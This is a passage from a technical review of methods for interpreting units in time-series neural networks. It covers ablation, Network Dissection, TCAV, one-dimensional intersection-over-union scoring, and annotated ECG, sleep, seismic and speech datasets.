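CPHAP did about 5 per cent better than LRP relevance scores under Gaussian noise. Under heavy zeroing, there was almost no difference, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between units. This is expected because the LRP score of an input value roughly estimates how much the activation changes when that value is set to zero, so keeping the input values with the highest scores is close to the best possible protection against zeroing.

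More seriously, CPHAP could hardly fail this test, because it preserves the whole receptive field of every highly activated node. Those nodes keep exactly the same values whatever happens elsewhere in the series. For example, the filter −1, 2, −1 still outputs 6 at an intact 0, 3, 0, however much noise is added to the rest. The activations changed overall only because the measure also includes the unit's other nodes.

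The random comparison makes this worse, because preserving any part of the recording is likely to beat preserving nothing. In the second layer of the gesture network, each window covers 102 steps and a unit has about six highly activated nodes per recording. Their windows cover 142 of the 945 steps if the nodes are consecutive, and up to 612 if the windows don't overlap. A fairer control would preserve the same number of windows of the same length at random positions.

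The test also does not check the descriptions or the clusters. If someone had labelled the intact spike "a slow fall", the result would have been the same. Changing values inside the window is more useful. In the ninth layer of the ResNet, one could keep the middle 31 of a window's 91 steps and replace the others with values from another recording. If the activation hardly changes, the description needs to cover only those 31 steps. If the description is correct, replacing just the described pattern should then lower the activation more than replacing an adjacent stretch of equal length and variability.

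### Removing the unit

We can test whether the network uses a unit by setting the unit's activation map to zero and running the rest of the network as before. A fall in accuracy shows that the unit matters, but it doesn't support any particular description of what the unit detects. Removing the filter −1, 2, −1 lowers accuracy by the same amount whether we call it a spike detector or a heartbeat detector.

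A description of a unit can be tested if it predicts which recordings will be affected when the unit is removed. If a unit responds to the pause at the end of gesture 3, removing the unit should lower the network's score for gesture 3 in recordings with the pause and make little difference in recordings of that gesture without it. If the score falls equally in both, the description is wrong or incomplete. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of test on audio networks, and most of their naming methods failed it.

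Zero may also be an unusual value for the unit. If its activation normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its average, or with the activation from a similar recording that lacks the pattern, is a milder change. As with the sparse features above, the effect should be compared with the effect of removing another unit that changes the layer by the same amount.

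A small effect from removing a unit does not refute its description either, because another unit may respond to the same pattern and the network may need only one of them. To test for this, one can remove all units with the same description at once and compare the effect with that of removing an equal number of randomly chosen units with equally large activations.

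## What segmentation labels add: comparison with image networks

When every concept has a mask, researchers can find all the units that share a description in one pass over the data, and they can compare two networks using the same list of concepts. Image researchers used Network Dissection for both purposes between 2017 and 2020. Most time series have no masks, but a few kinds have event annotations that can partly replace them.

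### Which units matched a concept

Zhou and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels against human judgement in AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise scenes. People first described each unit in their own words, and a unit counted as interpretable if other people accepted the description. Raters then judged whether the human description and the Network Dissection label fitted the image patches that activated the unit most strongly.

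| Layer | Units | Interpretable | Colours or textures | Objects | Network Dissection label accepted | Human description accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

In image networks, colours and textures are the most common labels in the early layers, and objects are the most common in the last. The labels were least reliable in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of the units well. Labels may have the same problem in time-series networks, because many units there respond to equally simple patterns, such as slopes and spikes.

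The shared list of concepts also made it possible to compare networks. Zhou and colleagues counted how many concepts had a detector in each network's last convolutional layer, and found more in newer, deeper designs than in AlexNet. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, greatly reduced the count in AlexNet, although accuracy stayed about the same (50.5 per cent with it and 50.0 without).

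### Rotating the units

A layer's units are only one set of axes for describing its activations. Suppose unit A has the value 6 for a spike and 0 for a rise, and unit B the reverse. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new units with the values 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(b − a), where a and b are the values of A and B. The first new unit is 4.2 for both patterns, so it doesn't distinguish them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it.

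Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If $f$ is the network up to that layer and $g$ is everything after it, then

$$g(f(x)) = g(Q^\top r), \qquad r = Q f(x)$$

so a network that receives the rotated values $r$ can give exactly the same answers. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. In a further test, they retrained the layers above from scratch, and accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 without the rotation and 51.7 with it.

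The experiment shows that single units in AlexNet are easier to interpret than random combinations of units, contrary to the usual view at the time. It also shows that high accuracy is no evidence of interpretable units. It doesn't show that the units are the best directions to study, since random directions are a weak baseline and a sparse autoencoder might find better ones. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) later used Network Dissection to revisit which axes are interpretable. The same test would be easy to run on a time-series network if its data had event annotations.

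### Removing matched units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed units that match a concept to test whether the network uses them. They also replaced the human-drawn object masks with ones generated by a segmentation network, so they could use images that nobody had annotated.

In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit detected airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as runways and hangars. Bau and colleagues then ranked the units by how much removing each one lowered the accuracy for ski resorts.

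| Units set to zero | Ski resort or not (chance: 50%) | Choice among 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units, which had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0 per cent. Results were similar for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent for that scene.

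These numbers help settle a disagreement about how much individual units matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class harms overall accuracy no more than removing others. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also concluded that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalises. However, with 365 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, so a unit can be vital for recognising ski resorts even if removing it barely changes overall accuracy.

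Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy rather than their names, so the ski resort experiment mainly shows that accuracy on each scene depends mostly on a few units. A second experiment tests the names more directly. It used a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, in this case of churches. They picked the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees and set them to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent, while buildings stayed intact and walls appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but hardly ever to trees or the sky, so a unit's effect also depends on the surrounding part of the picture.

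A forecasting network would allow a similar test, because its output is a series in which one can measure a pattern. If some units represent a daily peak, removing them should flatten the peak in the forecast without changing the trend.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best matches between units and concepts have an IoU of only about 0.3, that up to 37 units in one network match "airplane", and that a match does not reveal a unit's function. The removal experiments do reveal the function of some units. The other two objections remain valid, and "the airplane unit" is a misleading phrase because many units each partially detect the concept.

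Later methods relaxed the requirement that each unit match one listed word. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a search for the combination of concepts with the highest IoU, which fits a unit that responds to several concepts better than a single name does. CLIP-Dissect replaced segmentation masks with a model trained on captions. Oikarinen and colleagues count any single number computed from the input as a unit, including a sparse feature or a direction that combines many hidden units.

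### Concepts defined by examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for checking whether a concept such as "striped" affects a prediction such as "zebra". It needs examples of the concept but no masks.

1. Collect examples of the concept and a set of random counterexamples.
2. Run both sets through the network, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations in layer $l$ apart.
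3. Take the direction $v$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each input $x$ of class $k$, compute how the class score $h$ changes when the layer's activations $f_l(x)$ move slightly in this direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

5. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which $S(x)$ is positive.

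Even two random sets of pictures produce some direction $v$. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different counterexamples, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The TCAV score measures how consistent an effect is, but not how large. Suppose a layer has two units with values $a$ and $b$, and the concept's direction is (0.71, 0.71). If the class score is $a + b$, then $S$ is 1.4, and if it is $a - 0.99b$, then $S$ is 0.007. The TCAV score is 1 in both cases. When the class score is a weighted sum of the chosen layer's units, as here, $S$ is the same for every input, so the TCAV score from a single run can only be 0 or 1.

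Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to brain recordings in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*. They adapted BENDR, a model pretrained on unlabelled EEG, to recognise seizures and to distinguish left-fist from right-fist movements. The model's balanced accuracy, the average over the two classes, was 0.73 for seizures and 0.83 for fist movements.

For seizures, the concepts came from recordings in which experts had marked events. Two kinds of repeated discharge associated with epilepsy had significantly positive scores in nearly all five layers tested. A third pattern, the spike and slow wave, had a significant score only in the first layer. For fists, Madsen and colleagues built concepts without event labels. They estimated the activity of each brain area from the scalp recordings and assigned each four-second window to the area whose activity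 in a frequency band was most unusual.

Alpha activity in the right motor cortex, which controls the left hand, had a positive score for left-fist movement in every layer. The score for the left motor cortex was negative or not significant, and the primary visual cortex had no significant effect. The network therefore seems to use the difference between the two sides. Alpha waves normally weaken when an area becomes active, but both high and low activity counted as "unusual", so the result does not show whether the network responds to more alpha or less.

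Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, simulated their examples. A bearing consists of balls rolling between two rings, and a damaged ring produces an impact each time a ball passes the damage. For an outer ring, the number of impacts per second is

$$\frac{n}{2} f_r\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ the number of rotations per second, $d$ and $D$ the diameters of the ball and the bearing, and $\alpha$ the contact angle. For an inner ring, the minus becomes a plus. With nine balls, 30 rotations per second, $d/D = 0.2$ and a contact angle of zero, this gives 108 impacts per second for the outer ring and 162 for the inner ring.

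The positive examples were simulated vibrations with the correct impact rate, and the negative examples had random rates. Everything else varied in both sets, so the direction should represent the rate alone. Decker and colleagues trained five kinds of network to recognise healthy bearings and the two faults. On one dataset all five were highly accurate, but a linear classifier clearly separated the two sets of examples only in DenseNet and ResNet. The other three may represent the rate in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, or they may use something other than the rate. They may also respond unusually to simulated signals.

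DenseNet had higher scores than ResNet on this dataset, although their accuracy was almost identical. Decker and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer DenseNet, since it seems to rely more on the physics. That reason is weak if the score counts only signs. On a second dataset, with realistic damage, DenseNet's score was about 0.8 for outer-ring faults and much lower for inner-ring faults. It also recognised more of the outer-ring faults (89 per cent) than the inner-ring ones (60 per cent). The score may therefore be related to accuracy, but this evidence covers only two fault types in one network.

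### Labelled and label-free methods compared

TCAV needs much less annotation than Network Dissection, but someone still has to choose the concepts. The table compares both with the label-free methods from earlier sections.

| Method | What someone must supply | Result | Can a unit fail to match? | Can networks share one scale? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks (Network Dissection) | A mask for every concept | A name | Yes | Yes, with the same data, concepts and thresholds | Missing unlisted patterns, or choosing the nearest listed name |
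| Example sets (TCAV) | Examples with and without the concept | A name for a direction in a layer | Yes, a direction can fail the test | Partly, because the score ignores the size of the effect | Examples that share something besides the concept |
| Signal properties and recorded quantities | A formula or a second recording | A name | Yes | Yes, with the same data | Confusing quantities that change together |
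| Naming in words (CLIP-Dissect) | A model trained on data paired with text | A name | Only if the method allows "none" | Only with the same model and words | Names that are too general |
| Grouping windows or activations (CPHAP, PTAP, ECLAD-ts) | Recordings | A shape, a real example or a mask | Rarely | No, each network gets its own groups | Groups without meaning, or averages unlike any real window |
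| Sparse autoencoders | Recordings | A numbered feature | No, training always produces features | No, each network gets its own features | Features that change after retraining |

The best argument for labels is that they can show when a unit matches none of the listed concepts. If a unit has an IoU of only 0.01 with every concept, the method leaves it unnamed. K-means, by contrast, divides the windows of any unit into groups, even if the network is untrained. Labels also let two research groups check the same claim, because both use the same marked time steps for "spindle".

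However, choosing names from a list of labelled concepts can make a wrong name seem right. Network Dissection named one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". Holzapfel and colleagues object more broadly that a network may not use the concepts people label. For example, one of their networks relied mainly on the uninterrupted background, which few people would have listed.

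The two approaches work well in sequence. Grouping can suggest a pattern nobody had listed. Someone can then write a rule for it or mark it in new recordings, and score the unit against the resulting labels.

### Intersection over union in one dimension

For a time series, IoU compares two sets of time steps. Suppose a unit is active on steps 40 to 59, and an expert has marked an event on steps 50 to 79. The two sets share 10 steps (50 to 59) and together cover 40 steps (40 to 79), so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25.

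A delay lowers the score even if the unit responds to every event. If an event lasts $L$ steps and the unit is active for equally long but starts $d$ steps late, then for $d \le L$

$$IoU = \frac{L-d}{L+d}$$

For an event of 30 steps, a delay of 10 steps gives 0.5 and a delay of 30 gives 0. Moving the activation map back by a fixed number of steps corrects for the delay, as long as that number comes from other recordings.

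Long receptive fields cause a different error. Suppose a unit is active whenever any part of the event lies within its receptive field of $r$ steps. It is then active for $L + r - 1$ steps, and with no delay

$$IoU = \frac{L}{L+r-1}$$

For the same 30-step event, this gives 0.68 in the first layer of the ResNet from the first section ($r$ = 15), 0.25 in its ninth layer ($r$ = 91), and 0.05 in the third convolution of the gesture network ($r$ = 542). All three units detect the event without a miss, so a fixed cut-off would favour shallow layers.

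The score also depends on how one turns active nodes into a mask. Suppose a ninth-layer unit has one active node, at the centre of a 30-step event. Marking only that step gives a score of 1/30, or 0.03, while marking the node's whole 91-step receptive field gives 30/91, or 0.33. A threshold that selects only 0.5 per cent of the steps caps the score for events that fill much of the recording, as it does for the gesture classes in the first section. Setting the threshold so that the unit marks the same share of steps as the event removes this cap.

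Some units respond only to the start of an event. A unit that is active for only the first 3 steps of each 30-step event has an IoU of 0.1, even if it responds to every event and at no other time. Counting events is a fairer test of such units. The two quantities to measure are the share of events with a response near their start and the share of responses near the start of an event. If both are high, "start of the event" is a better name for the unit than "event".

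### Series with annotated events

Heart traces are the most promising case. *ECG-DelNet* (2020) trains a one-dimensional version of an image segmentation network on the QT database, which has 105 recordings with marks for the three main parts of a heartbeat (the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave). The network found at least 98.7 per cent of the real waves of each type (its recall). Of the waves it marked, 90.1 per cent were real for P waves and over 98 per cent for the other two types (its precision).

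*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) notes that public heart-trace datasets largely lack wave boundaries, and uses a network to mark the waves. The network's precision and recall were both 1.000 for QRS complexes, and its lowest score was a precision of 0.937 for P waves. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced human masks of images with those of a segmentation network, and the same can therefore be done for heart traces. The heart-trace labels may even be more accurate, since the image segmentation network had a mean IoU of only 23.4 per cent for objects. However, the figures are not directly comparable, because finding a wave is easier than placing its edges exactly.

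Marks on sleep recordings are less certain. Sleep spindles are bursts of 11 to 16 Hz activity that usually last between half a second and two seconds. Kaulen, Schwabedal and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced sleep spindle identification with neural networks*, point out that even highly trained raters differ substantially from each other and from their own earlier marks. The MODA project therefore combines the marks of several raters into a consensus. If one rater marks steps 50 to 79 and another marks steps 55 to 89, the IoU between their marks is 25/40, or about 0.63. A unit that scores 0.6 against either rater then agrees with that rater about as well as the other rater does.

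Labels on earthquake records mark moments rather than intervals. Zhu and Beroza (2018), in *PhaseNet*, trained a network on the arrival times that analysts had marked for two kinds of seismic wave, P and S. Computing IoU requires widening each moment into an interval, and the width largely determines the score. A unit active for the 10 steps around the arrival scores 1 against a 10-step interval and 0.25 against a 40-step one. The time between the unit's peak and the marked arrival is a better measure. Analysts may pick different times for the same wave, and their disagreement provides a natural margin of error for this measure.

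Speech researchers have come closest to Network Dissection for time series, though they use scores other than IoU. Their recordings often have labels for phones, the individual sounds of speech. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) links a unit to a phone if the unit is active in more than a set percentage of the short frames with that label. The sets of linked units were similar for similar phones, and they also reflected the speaker's gender and pitch. On its own, the percentage rule has the fault described in the previous section, because a unit that is active nearly all the time would be linked to every phone.

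Other studies used the labels to measure timing. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (2020) averages unit responses around each labelled sound. In the second layer, responses to a vowel and to the consonant T peaked near the middle of the sound, so delay would hardly lower the units' IoU. An input optimised for the five units most responsive to the vowel was strong around 700 and 1,900 Hz, which are typical of that vowel.

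*Towards Visually Grounded Sub-Word Speech Unit Discovery* (2019) found a different pattern in a network trained on pictures with spoken captions. It combines the 256 activation maps of the second convolutional layer into one curve:

$$e[n] = \sqrt{\sum_f A[n,f]^2}$$

where $A[n,f]$ is the value of unit $f$ at frame $n$. The peaks of this curve tended to coincide with the annotated boundaries between phones. A unit that responds to such transitions would have a low IoU with every phone, so the boundaries themselves belong on the list of concepts.

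For sleep, the evidence about units is less formal. *REM Sleep Stage Identification with Raw Single-Channel EEG* compares learned filters with spindles and other known markers by eye, and uses rank correlation as a first numerical comparison. In *Deep learning for automated feature discovery and classification of sleep stages*, Sokolovsky, Guerrero and colleagues trained a convolutional network on labels for 30-second stretches of sleep. They examined its responses to real and artificial signals and found that it had learned to pick out spindles and slow waves, although the labels did not mark either.

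Scoring that network by IoU would need care, because a unit that detects every spindle and nothing else could still score low. The network's first six convolutions have filters 100 steps wide, so a node in the sixth has a receptive field of 595 steps, or about six seconds. A sixth-layer unit that is active exactly when its receptive field includes part of a one-second spindle would have an IoU of 100/694, or 0.14.
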